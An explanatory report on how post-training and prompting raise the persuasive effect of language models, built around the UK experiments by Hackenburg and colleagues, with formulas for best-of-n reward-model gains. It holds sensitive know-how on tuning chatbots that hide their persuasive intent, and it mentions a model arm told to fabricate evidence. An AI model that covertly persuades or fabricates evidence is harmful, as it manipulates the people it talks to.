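# How training after release and prompting make language models more persuasive

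## How a language model is adjusted and how persuasion is measured

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers experiments up to October 2025, defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to move what a person thinks, feels or does towards a chosen goal. A developer who wants a more persuasive model can build a larger one, or adjust an existing one with further training or written instructions. Adjustment is much cheaper, and people outside the large AI companies can do it too.

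### From raw text to a persuasive chatbot

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, reports three survey experiments with 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK (the UK experiments). One position the chatbots had to defend was that Britain should allow housing on poor-quality parts of the green belt (the protected land around its cities), such as scrub or car parks.

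The model behind a chatbot first goes through initial training, or pre-training, in which software adjusts the model's parameters, billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. Researchers express the scale of this stage as effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15.6 trillion word fragments. At about six operations per parameter per fragment, that took roughly 7.5 × 10²³ operations. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o took about fifty times as many. After this stage alone, a model is not yet good at conversation. If asked whether to build on the green belt, it may well produce three more questions about planning law, because questions on the web often come in lists.

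Post-training is any training that follows a model's initial training. Most of it has a general purpose, such as making the model answer questions and hold a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, trained their raw models on 100,000 ordinary dialogues. Persuasion post-training is meant to make a model, such as the housing chatbot, better at changing people's minds. By convention, the term also covers using a second, trained model to select the chatbot's replies.

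Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. Someone collects dialogues in which an arguer increased people's support for building on the green belt, then trains the chatbot further so that it is more likely to produce similar text. The chatbot can learn the style of successful arguments, but the training doesn't identify which sentences persuaded people, and it leaves out the conversations that failed.

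A reward model scores replies instead of writing them. It is trained on past conversations and the listeners' opinions before and after each one. Given the conversation so far and a possible next reply, such as one about car parks and scrubland, it predicts how far the listener's opinion will move.

Best-of-n selection uses those forecasts to choose among draft replies. The chatbot drafts n replies, say twelve, to a listener who worries about losing the countryside. The reward model scores all twelve, and the listener sees only the one with the highest score. The chatbot's parameters don't change. The operator pays to generate twelve drafts for every reply, and gains little if the drafts are nearly alike.

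Preference optimisation trains a chatbot on pairs of replies to the same listener, with a record of which reply did better. For a worried listener, one reply might be about empty car parks and the other about rents. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, so the chatbot learns from the difference between them as well as from the better reply. After training, it doesn't need a second model to select its replies.

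In reinforcement learning, the chatbot learns from its own attempts. It argues for the housing policy, receives a score for the result, shifts towards whatever scored well, and tries again, usually many thousands of times. Noels and colleagues describe a debt-collection system that Kong and colleagues trained this way to persuade people to repay what they owed. Using real listeners for so many attempts is slow and expensive, so a developer may replace them with a simulated listener, a second language model that plays the person being persuaded.

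Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The operator puts an instruction before the conversation, where the listener cannot see it, and the model follows it. In the simplest version, the operator tells the housing chatbot to be as persuasive as it can. A strategy prompt also names a technique, such as telling a story about a family that cannot find a home or appealing to the listener's sense of fairness. The information prompt is the strategy prompt whose technique is to give facts and evidence, such as figures on how much green belt land is already derelict.

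Public accounts tend to blur these methods. The University of Oxford press release *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes a researcher on the UK experiments as saying that very small models can be "fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". The small model's gain in those experiments came from best-of-n selection. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced no statistically clear improvement, so someone trying to repeat the result from the press release would probably start with the wrong method.

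### What open weights allow

In practice, "weights" means the same thing as parameters. An open-weight model, such as Llama, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. The smallest open-weight models run on a laptop. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can apply every method above to it.

A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers send it text and receive replies through a service. This lets them use strategy prompts and best-of-n selection, in which they might request twelve replies and use a separate reward model to select one. They cannot change the model's parameters unless the company offers this as a product. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore used the closed models in their study either unmodified or with a reward model selecting among replies, and used supervised fine-tuning only on the open models.

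Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, so the distinction between open and closed models is not absolute. In the UK experiments, the researchers made their reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. But a customer who does this gives the company the training data, never holds the resulting model, and can lose access to it. With open weights, no company receives the data or can withdraw access. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an actor with limited resources could therefore train an open model to get around safeguards that developers build, now or later, into their largest closed models.

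### Measuring a change of opinion

An experiment on the housing chatbot would run roughly as follows. Each participant first rates several statements about building on the green belt from 0 to 100, and the average is the starting opinion. A computer then assigns participants at random. Some talk to the chatbot. The rest form a control group, which in the UK experiments chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as cats or dogs. Everyone then answers the same questions again. The persuasive effect is

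effect = average final opinion of the chatbot group − average final opinion of the control group,

and its unit is the percentage point (pp), one point on the 0–100 scale.

Suppose both groups start at 50, the chatbot group ends at 61 and the control group ends at 52. The effect is the chatbot group's change of 11 pp minus the control group's change of 2 pp, or 9 pp. Subtracting the control group's change removes the small drift that occurs when people answer the same question twice, whether or not anyone has argued with them. Random assignment matters too, because if participants could choose whom to talk to, those already warming to the idea might choose the housing chatbot, and their change would be wrongly attributed to it. Researchers usually also adjust for starting opinion in the statistics, because people who begin high tend to end high, and removing that predictable part makes the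 estimate more precise.

The same design works for written text. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers gave their views on a 0–100 scale before and after reading each of five paragraphs. One of the five, an informational paragraph on an unrelated topic, served as the control.

To compare two versions of a chatbot, researchers also assign participants at random to the versions. The difference between the versions' effects is the gain from whatever distinguishes them, such as a reward model or a line in the prompt. These gains are small compared with how much people's opinions vary, so the samples have to be large. With several thousand participants in the comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of their unadjusted Llama-3.1-8B at 5.9 pp, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.1 to 6.8. A study of two hundred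 people could not reliably distinguish a chatbot with a 6 pp effect from one with a 9 pp effect.

An effect of 9 pp is an average across all listeners, not the share who changed sides. It would be the same if every listener moved nine points or if one in ten moved ninety and the rest did not move. Some researchers do report the share of people who agree, also in percentage points, so the two kinds of figure are easy to confuse. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues in which 24.4% of people who had read nothing agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 43.5% of those who had read an article by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. That 19-point difference is in the share of people who agreed, so it cannot be compared directly with the housing chatbot's 9-point average.

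The measured effect also depends on participants' initial views. In the UK experiments, the average effect across conditions was 9.4 pp, but it was 15.2 pp among participants who initially disagreed with the stance. Someone who already rates the housing policy 90 out of 100 can move up by only ten points. Two studies of the same chatbot can therefore report different effects just because one included more opponents. The timing of the second rating is also worth checking, since nearly all experiments collect it within minutes of the conversation and follow-ups weeks later are rare.

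### Why 51% and 3 pp can be the same result

Researchers report gains in two ways. The absolute gain is the difference between two effects in pp, and the relative gain is that difference divided by the smaller, original effect. The small Llama model in the UK experiments had an effect of about 6 pp before the reward model and about 9 pp with it:

9 − 6 = 3 pp, and 3 ÷ 6 = 50%.

The less rounded estimates are 5.72 and 8.57 pp, a gain of 2.85 pp or, again, 50%. They come from an analysis that counts the starting opinion of people who dropped out as their final one. The abstract of the *Science* paper states that post-training raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". This is a relative increase, so on a starting effect of 6 pp it amounts to 3.06 pp. It does not mean that half of all listeners changed their minds or that opinions moved by 51 points.

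Relative gains also depend heavily on the starting point. The same 3 pp added to a model that already moves people by 12 pp is a gain of 25%. Relative gains can also make two methods look further apart than they are. The abstract reports gains of 27% for prompting and 51% for post-training, a ratio of almost two to one. In absolute terms, prompting added 2.26 pp (from 8.34 pp with the bare instruction to 10.60 pp with the information prompt) and post-training added 3 pp. The absolute figure is more useful for judging what a method would do to public opinion, and a percentage is almost impossible to interpret without its starting effect.

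### Outcomes that are not opinion change

Many studies of "persuasiveness" never measure whether anyone's opinion changed. Most often, they instead ask participants to read a text and rate how convincing it seems. These ratings partly reflect whether participants already agreed with the text. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants who favoured a proposition rated the model arguing for it as more persuasive, while participants who were critical of it gave higher ratings to the critical model. The changes in their opinions followed a substantially different pattern. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* cites earlier research showing that people are often persuaded by messages they like, but that making them like a message more does not necessarily change their attitudes. A housing chatbot tuned on ratings could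 therefore become very good at pleasing people who already want the houses built.

Engagement, meaning likes, shares and clicks, is an even less direct measure of persuasion. Noels and colleagues report that Coppolillo and colleagues trained a model with only 2 billion parameters to maximise engagement, and that it beat far larger models at writing posts that spread through a social network. This is evidence of reach, not necessarily of persuasion, because people share posts they agree with and posts that make them angry. A widely shared message about the green belt may not have changed any reader's mind.

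A simulated listener's belief is even easier to collect, but like a reward model's score, it is a prediction about people rather than an observation of them. Such predictions have a mixed record. Durmus and colleagues found that a language model's persuasiveness scores correlated poorly with actual changes in people's attitudes. In a study by Doudkin and colleagues, simulations predicted that personalised chatbots would significantly increase environmentally friendly habits, but human participants showed no such increase. Noels and colleagues consider the debt-collection system an exception because its reward model learned from real repayments and its scores agreed closely with expert ratings. However, expert ratings are also judgements, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a match with new repayments would have been.

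Behaviour is a separate outcome, and in some ways the most important one. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions, and compared conditions that differed in model and prompt. The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen conditions in one study and 0.18 across eight in another. With so few conditions, the studies could have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, a percentage-point gain in opinion is not a reason to expect a similar gain in signatures or votes.

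### The question and where it came from

Before 2025, most experiments tested whether language models could persuade people at all, and whether larger ones did it better. In 2024, Goldstein and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could write propaganda nearly as effective as the human original. The same year, Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that newer, more capable models wrote more persuasive arguments than smaller ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also released a large comparison in 2024, covering models from about 70 million parameters up to GPT-4. They found that persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of size, so each equal gain required multiplying the model's size again. These results came from single written messages, not conversations. But if increasing size was already bringing smaller gains, specialised training was an obvious next thing to study, and Noels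 and colleagues interpreted the evidence that way.

Who can use highly persuasive models depends on which adjustments raise persuasiveness, by how much, and at what cost. If persuasive power came mainly from scale, it would be concentrated in the few organisations able to build or rent the largest models. If a modest amount of post-training can make a laptop-sized model just as persuasive, more people and governments could use it. Hackenburg and colleagues give the examples of people who run networks of fake accounts for money or ideology and states that want to stir up unrest abroad. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff helped run the UK experiments, wrote in *How do AI models persuade?* that there was little evidence so far of anyone using such systems to persuade people maliciously at scale, and that this might change as the technology advances.

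## A reward model that picks the most persuasive of several replies

Best-of-n selection with a reward model was the most effective persuasion post-training in the UK experiments. It raised the persuasive effect of the smallest chatbot in the test by half, but did much less for models that AI companies had already tuned heavily for general use.

### How the UK experiments worked

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three online studies and recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Many participants joined more than one study.

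| Study | Dates | Responses | Models that argued | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dec 2024 – Jan 2025 | 29,560 | 13 models, from Qwen1.5-0.5B (half a billion parameters) to GPT-4o | Effect of model size; collecting conversations for training |
| 2 | Mar – Apr 2025 | 27,605 | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | Supervised fine-tuning and the reward model |
| 3 | Apr – May 2025 | 19,812 | GPT-4o (August 2024 and March 2025 versions), GPT-4.5, Grok-3 from the company xAI | The reward model on company-tuned models |

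Each participant first passed a short writing test, and a computer then assigned them a political position at random. Before and after the conversation, they rated three statements about whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse), and whether it would have good consequences. After explaining their first ratings in a text box, they chatted with a model for two to ten turns. Participants received their fixed payment even if they stopped after two turns, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers instructed the model to win support for the position, to strengthen the support of people who already agreed, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

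The studies used 707 positions. Participants in study 1 first discussed one of ten positions from YouGov polls, then had a second conversation, always with GPT-4o, about one of the other 697. Studies 2 and 3 used these 697 again. The researchers assembled them from YouGov topics and from policies that GPT-4o generated in 15 areas, and removed unclear or irrelevant entries by hand. They call the set politically balanced, although by their own classification 49% of the 697 positions lean towards Labour and 31% towards the Conservatives.

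Within each study, the computer also randomly assigned each participant a model, a version of that model, and one of eight prompts for it to follow, and randomly decided whether the model received personal details such as the participant's written reasons. One prompt was just an instruction to be persuasive, and the other seven described techniques. Because the computer assigned these factors separately, researchers can compare all the conversations that used the reward model with all those that did not, with a similar mix of topics and prompts in each group. The fine-tuned Llama models in study 2 were an exception because they received no strategy prompt.

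A fifth of participants were in the control group for the first conversation of study 1. In studies 2 and 3, only 5% were (1,415 and 1,052 people, respectively). Small control groups make estimates of the absolute effects less precise. They have little effect on estimates of what the reward model added, because comparing two versions of the same chatbot doesn't require a control group.

In smaller arms, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation, and others talked with a version of Llama-3.1-405B instructed to fabricate evidence. The team also contacted participants from study 1 again after a month. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, at slightly different rates across groups. The main results barely change when the researchers assume that dropouts kept their starting opinions.

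### Training the reward model

Most reward models learn from choices. A person compares two replies and picks the better one, and training adjusts the model's scores until they predict such choices well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If replies i and j have scores r<sub>i</sub> and r<sub>j</sub>, the probability that a judge prefers i is

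P(i preferred to j) = e<sup>r<sub>i</sub></sup> ÷ (e<sup>r<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>r<sub>j</sub></sup>).

If one reply scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. Such a score measures only what people prefer, but Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on measurements of people's opinions.

The researchers began with 56,283 conversations from study 1. The article's main text describes these as conversations with GPT-4o, while the supplement describes them as all of that study's chat data. The supplement's sample sizes support its description, because GPT-4o took part in only about 36,600 conversations that ended with a recorded opinion. There were about 48,000 persuasive conversations across all models, so the training set probably also included neutral chats from the control group.

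The researchers then cut each conversation into partial dialogues. A three-turn conversation about the green belt would produce three examples, containing the first turn, the first two turns, and all three turns. If the listener's support rose by 12 points, all three examples would be labelled with that increase. Participants in study 1 sent about 376,000 messages, so this step multiplied the training material several times over. The independent evidence didn't grow at the same rate, because each listener still provided only one change of opinion.

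For every partial dialogue, the reward model had to predict the overall persuasive impact at the end of the conversation. It also had to predict

- whether the listener gave the latest message a "thumbs up";
- what the listener would write next;
- how the listener would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy.

The reward model chose replies using only its prediction of persuasive impact. The extra tasks were meant to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises quirks of its training data and then does badly on new cases. Learning to predict a listener's next objection presumably teaches the model something about how listeners react, which should help it judge a reply it has never seen. The team trained GPT-4o on all these tasks. About half the examples also included personal details such as the listener's age, ideology and trust in AI.

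Every partial dialogue is labeled with the conversation's final result, so the score for an early reply is a prediction of that result. An opening question about the listener's village can score highly even if it changes nobody's mind at that moment, as long as conversations that began with such questions tended to end in persuasion. However, the prediction is based on how conversations continued in study 1, where no reward model selected the later replies.

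The randomisation in study 1 makes these forecasts more trustworthy than forecasts from ordinary chat logs. In ordinary logs, one kind of argument might precede large changes of opinion because it mostly reached people who were easy to persuade. In study 1, the computer assigned models and prompts at random, and a language model also chooses partly at random among its possible replies. A difference in outcomes after two kinds of reply is therefore more likely to come from the replies.

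A reward model can predict final opinions accurately and still be poor at picking the most persuasive reply. Much of the variation in final opinions comes from differences between listeners, such as how firmly they hold their views. When the reward model compares twelve replies to the same person, that person's stubbornness is the same for all twelve, so it cannot affect the ranking. The scores are useful only if they separate more persuasive replies from less persuasive ones for one listener at one point in the conversation. In their account of the training, the researchers do not report how well the scores do this, so evidence that the scores were useful has to come from the experiments on people.

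### What happens at each turn, and how much it can gain

A chatbot drafted 12 replies per turn in study 2 and 20 in study 3, and the reward model scored them during the conversation to select which one to send. A comparison group talked to the same chatbot, but it drafted only one reply per turn.

A short formula gives the gain to expect from one such choice. Suppose that each draft, if sent, would have some true effect on the listener's final opinion. Let σ be the standard deviation of these true effects among the drafts, in percentage points, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores and the true effects, from 0 for a useless reward model to 1 for a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, then

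expected gain per choice ≈ ρ × σ × m,

where m is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reasoning takes two steps. The winner's score lies, on average, m standard deviations above the mean score. A draft whose score is one standard deviation above the mean has a true effect that is, on average, only ρ standard deviations above the mean, and each of those is worth σ percentage points.

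Suppose a listener worries about losing the countryside, and the true effects of the chatbot's twelve drafts have a standard deviation of 1 pp. With ρ = 0.3 and m = 1.63, the expected gain is 0.3 × 1 × 1.63, or about 0.5 pp. That is small, but the reward model chooses again at every turn, and if the gains add up, five turns would give nearly 2.5 pp.

More drafts help less and less:

| Drafts per turn (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 100 |
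|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.63 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

Four drafts give more than 60% of the expected gain from 12. Going from 12 to 20 takes two-thirds more drafting and scoring but raises the expected gain by only about 15%. Even 100 drafts would raise it by only 54% over 12. An operator who wants a larger gain would do better to improve the reward model or make the drafts more varied, because the gain is proportional to both the reward model's accuracy (ρ) and the variation among drafts (σ).

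The winning draft's score overstates how persuasive it is, because picking the highest score favours drafts that the reward model overrates as well as drafts that are really better. With ρ = 0.3 and twelve drafts, the winner's score is 1.63 standard deviations above average, but its true effect is only about 0.49 standard deviations above average.

Under the bell-curve assumption, each additional draft still helps at least a little. A real reward model can do worse if its errors follow a pattern. Suppose it gives slightly too much credit for percentages. With twelve drafts about the green belt, the winner might contain one figure too many. With ten thousand, the winner might score very highly but contain so many statistics that no one would finish reading it. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for cases where the score keeps rising after the true effect has started to fall. Best-of-n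 selection with a small n offers some protection, because it cannot make any reply more than n times as likely as it was before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and a chatbot trained for long enough against a flawed reward model can drift towards replies it would almost never have written at the start.

### What the reward model added

Hackenburg and colleagues report the following persuasive effects, measured against the control group. The last columns give the difference and the relative gain.

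| Study | Model | Without reward model (pp) | With reward model (pp) | Gain (pp) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 | +51% |
| 2 | Llama-3.1-405B | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 | +28% |
| 2 | GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 | −3% |
| 2 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 | −2% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 | +1% |
| 3 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 | +3% |
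| 3 | Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 | +7% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 | +12% |
| 3 | GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 | +8% |

The 51% in the *Science* abstract comes from the top row (3.04 ÷ 5.93 = 0.51). The reward model alone produced that gain. Adding supervised fine-tuning took the small Llama model to 9.07 pp, but the extra 0.10 pp is well within the margin of error.

The 51% is also close to the best case in the data, because it comes from the model with the weakest starting effect. The reward model added 2.35 pp to the fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.12 pp to both the ordinary and the fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-405B. Across all the Llama versions, the average gain was 2.32 pp (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75). With more than 19,000 people in this comparison, the gain is very unlikely to be chance, but there is no strong evidence that it was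 greater for the small model than for the large one. An average gain of about 2.3 pp on a starting effect of 7.3 pp, or roughly a third, is a fairer summary than 51%.

With the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B reached 8.97 pp, compared with 8.55 pp for the unassisted August 2024 version of GPT-4o in the same study. The confidence intervals, 8.06 to 9.88 and 7.30 to 9.79, overlap almost completely, so the small model matched GPT-4o, but it is unclear whether it did better. It remained about 2.5 pp behind GPT-4.5. The University of Oxford press release claims that very small models can match massive proprietary ones, which is true for the August 2024 GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 but not for the most persuasive models that the same researchers tested.

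Both Llama models had slightly shorter conversations with the reward model, so conversation length doesn't explain the gain. Llama-3.1-8B sent an average of 6.4 messages per conversation without the reward model and 5.9 with it. Perhaps listeners felt the matter was settled, or they lost patience while the system drafted and scored twelve replies.

The shorter conversations also show that the effect of a reward model depends heavily on what it learns to predict. Chai Research, a chatbot company, describes using the same selection method to retain users, which it measures by the share of new users who still send a message on day 30. Because that is difficult to measure, its researchers use average conversation length as a stand-in. A reward model trained to favor longer conversations might well have rejected some of the replies that changed opinions in the UK experiments. The company also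 reports that results improved roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data, from about 10,000 examples to about 60 million. If forecasts of opinion change improve in the same way, a larger collection of conversations would raise ρ, though each further gain would need many times more data.

### Why the company-tuned models gained less

The reward model produced no measurable gain for the three OpenAI models in study 2, where the average change was −0.08 pp (confidence interval −1.05 to 0.88). In study 3, the four company-tuned models gained 0.80 pp on average (0.33 to 1.26). These results are compatible, because study 2 had fewer than 700 people in each relevant group and its interval includes the gain found in study 3. Combining the two studies, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gain of 0.63 pp on a starting effect of 9.8 pp. The increase from 12 to 20 drafts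 can't explain much of the difference between the studies, because it should enlarge a gain by only about 15%.

The gain for company-tuned models is probably real, but only about a quarter as large as the gain for the Llama models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that company tuning makes a model's replies more consistent, which gives the reward model less variation to choose from (a smaller σ in the formula).

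The results allow a rough estimate of this effect's size. Listeners in the Llama groups sent about five messages each, so the reward model made about five choices per conversation. If the gains add up evenly, a total gain of 2.32 pp is about 0.46 pp per choice. Dividing by an m of 1.63 gives a ρσ of about 0.28 pp. Study 3 had nearly six choices per conversation, a total gain of 0.80 pp and an m of 1.87, which gives a ρσ of about 0.08 pp. The product was three to four times smaller for the company-tuned models. The opinion figures are not enough to tell whether σ was smaller because the drafts were too alike, or ρ was smaller because the reward model was worse at ranking them.

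Model size doesn't explain why some models gained more than others. Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o were trained with almost the same effective compute, by the researchers' estimates, yet the Llama model gained 2.12 pp while the August 2024 GPT-4o showed no clear gain in either study. A limit on how far listeners can be persuaded doesn't fit the data either. If listeners were close to such a limit, the most persuasive models should have gained least, but in study 3 GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o were the most persuasive at the start and gained most.

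Unfamiliar replies are also unlikely to be why the reward model did badly. About two-thirds of the conversations in study 1 were with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If familiarity mattered, the reward model should have done best when ranking that model's drafts, but it achieved almost nothing there. That result supports the low-variety explanation, at least for GPT-4o.

The same pattern could also arise if the reward model learned mainly to recognise writing that resembles a strong model's. Its training data mixed strong persuaders with very weak ones. In study 1, Qwen1.5-0.5B moved people by 1.24 pp and Llama-3.1-405B by 8.70 pp. Such a reward model would help a weaker model a great deal by discarding its clumsy drafts, but it would help GPT-4o little, because all of GPT-4o's drafts already read like a strong model's. This explanation still involves low variety among GPT-4o's drafts,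 but it implies that the reward model brings weak models up to an existing standard and might not help any model exceed that standard by much. The gains for GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o count against the strongest version of this explanation, because both models were already more persuasive than anything in the training data.

The researchers compare the average spread of the reward model's scores for each chatbot's drafts as evidence of low variety. This comparison is relevant but inconclusive. The scores may be close because the drafts would have similar effects, or because the reward model doesn't detect differences that would matter to a listener. A more direct test would make a company-tuned model draft more varied replies, for example by adding randomness to its choice of words, and check whether the gain from using the reward model grows.

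### Whether the gain is a lower bound

Hackenburg and colleagues describe their estimate as likely a lower bound on what a reward model can achieve. The computer assigned one prompt to each conversation, and every draft followed it. If the prompt called for storytelling, the reward model chose among twelve attempts at a story and could not pick a statistic instead. The researchers chose this design to measure the reward model's contribution separately from the prompt's, but it also made the drafts less varied.

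Drawing drafts from several prompts might increase the gain, because the variance between strategies would add to the variance within each one. If the two variances were equal, σ would rise by a factor of √2, or 41%, and under the formula the gain would rise with it as long as ρ stayed the same. But ρ might fall, because comparing a story with a list of figures may be harder than comparing two stories.

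Part of the additional gain from choosing across prompts would be available without a reward model. The strategies differ in their average effect, so an operator could use the best prompt in every conversation. Choosing across prompts improves on that only if the best strategy varies between listeners or within a conversation. The researchers' results on personal data suggest that listeners differ only modestly in what persuades them. Choosing across prompts would therefore probably improve more on the tested system than on a well-chosen prompt combined with the reward model.

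The estimate may also be too high for some uses of the method. Studies 2 and 3 used the same 697 positions discussed in study 1, with an average of about 37 persuasive conversations on each. The participants came from the same recruitment website, and some were the same people. The experiments show that the reward model worked for new conversations on familiar topics. Its scores could be less accurate, and the gain smaller, for an issue that appeared last week or for listeners in another country.

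### The large model behind the small one

Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, wrote the replies that matched GPT-4o in persuasiveness, but a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose them. The system therefore still needed a large proprietary model. GPT-4o had also conducted most of the conversations in the training data.

This qualifies the conclusion that people with few resources could use the technique to get around the safeguards on closed models. The experiment shows that a small model's drafts include replies good enough to match GPT-4o, but it doesn't show whether a small model could identify them. Recognising a persuasive reply may be easier than writing one, and an operator could train an open-weight model, instead of a closed one, on the same prediction tasks. An operator could also use the reward model in advance to produce training data, so that the chatbot learns to write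 high-scoring replies without choosing among several drafts. Chai Research describes a similar plan to use reinforcement learning to make a chatbot's single draft perform as well as one chosen by best-of-n selection.

How well these alternatives would work depends on how much accuracy a cheaper reward model loses. The gain is proportional to ρ, the correlation between the reward model's scores and true effects, so halving ρ would reduce the gain for Llama-3.1-8B from 3 pp to about 1.5 pp. Its total effect would then be about 7.5 pp, roughly 1 pp below that of the August 2024 GPT-4o.

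## Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues, essays and posts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a chatbot on text that has already persuaded people. The largest experiment found almost no gain from this, and a smaller one found a clear gain only against an unusual comparison model. The method would still be cheaper to run than a reward model, because the developer pays for the training once and the chatbot then writes single replies at the normal price, whereas an operator using a reward model pays for a dozen or more drafts and a scoring step at every turn.

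### Copying the best conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues drew their training dialogues from study 1 of the UK experiments. They discarded every conversation with six weak models, among them Llama-3.1-8B, because those models moved people less on average than a single 200-word message from GPT-4o, which moved them 6.1 pp. For each remaining conversation, they predicted the listener's final opinion from the starting opinion, the issue, the listener's confidence and interest in it, and details such as age, party and trust in AI. They then subtracted the prediction from the listener's actual final rating, so someone predicted to end at 55 who ended at 80 had an unexplained change of +25 pp. The researchers kept the quarter of conversations with the largest positive unexplained changes, a total of 10,302. They trained on 9,270 and held back the rest for testing.

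The prediction step filters out some examples that only appear persuasive. Choosing by final rating alone would favour listeners who already agreed, and choosing by raw change in rating would favour issues on which people are easily persuaded.

Both Llama models were then fine-tuned for three passes through the training set. Across the two, fine-tuning increased the persuasive effect by an estimated 0.26 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.69, p = .23). The small model's effect rose from 5.93 to 6.72 points and the large model's from 7.64 to 7.81 points.

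The small Llama had the most room to improve. Well over half of the eligible dialogues came from GPT-4o, which was 2.6 pp more persuasive than the small Llama in study 2. If fine-tuning had transferred GPT-4o's persuasive skill as well as its style, the Llama should have closed most of that gap. It gained 0.79 pp, and the published standard errors imply an interval of roughly −0.3 to 1.8 pp.

Fine-tuning changed how the models behaved, so a failed training run doesn't explain why opinions moved so little. The fine-tuned models made 0.42 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, a larger share of their claims was accurate, and listeners' ratings of how much they had learned rose by 1.2 points on a 100-point scale.

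The comparison is not quite like for like, though, because only the ordinary Llama models had one of the eight prompts. The group sizes confirm this. Of the 26,935 people assigned to a persuasive conversation in Study 2, 17,109 had a chatbot with an assigned prompt, and the other 9,826 were exactly the people in the fine-tuned groups.

In study 2, the eight prompts were on average about 0.46 pp more persuasive than the bare instruction to be persuasive. If the fine-tuned models behaved like models with that bare instruction, the lack of these prompts lowered their persuasiveness by about the same amount, and a fairer estimate of the gain from fine-tuning would be around 0.7 pp. An operator would probably not care about this correction, because the information prompt was about 1.6 pp more persuasive than the eight-prompt average across the models in study 2. A paragraph of instructions therefore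 increased persuasiveness more than fine-tuning on 9,270 dialogues did.

Fine-tuning didn't clearly change how much the reward model added, either. The reward model's gain was 2.45 pp on the ordinary models and 2.19 pp on the fine-tuned ones, a difference of −0.26 pp (−1.11 to 0.60, p = .56). Training on a narrow set of successes might make a chatbot's drafts more alike and leave the reward model less to choose from. The estimate is consistent with this, but the interval includes both a one-point drop and a half-point increase.

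### Why choosing winners mostly chooses luck

The unexplained change in a conversation is the sum of two parts, which the researchers could not observe separately. The first is how persuasive the chatbot's side was, meaning the average effect that such arguments would have on many listeners. The second is everything particular to that listener on that day, such as stubbornness, mood or a careless rating.

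Suppose the sums have a standard deviation of 16 pp, close to the 15 pp or so that the published standard errors imply, and that true persuasiveness has a standard deviation of 3 pp. The second number is an assumption, but not a stingy one: the average effects of the eight prompts differed by less than 4 pp from the worst to the best. On a bell curve, the top quarter lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected conversations appear to be better by

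1.27 × 16 = 20.3 pp.

True persuasiveness accounts for only 3² ÷ 16², or 3.5%, of the variance. The selected conversations are therefore truly better by only

20.3 × 0.035 = 0.7 pp.

The other 19.6 pp comes from luck and from listeners who were easy to persuade. A chatbot that copied the selected dialogues perfectly would gain 0.7 pp over one that copied average dialogues. This happens to match the estimate corrected for the missing prompts, but the match depends on the assumed spread. With a true standard deviation of 2 pp, the expected gain falls to 0.3 pp, and with 5 pp it rises to 2 pp.

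A stricter cut helps less than one might hope. The best 1% of conversations would be truly better by about 1.5 pp, and only some 400 dialogues would be left to train on. More listeners per text would help much more, because their individual quirks average out:

| Listeners per text | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage of the top quarter (pp) | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

A researcher can show the same essay to twenty people, but repeating a conversation is harder because each person will raise different objections for the chatbot to answer.

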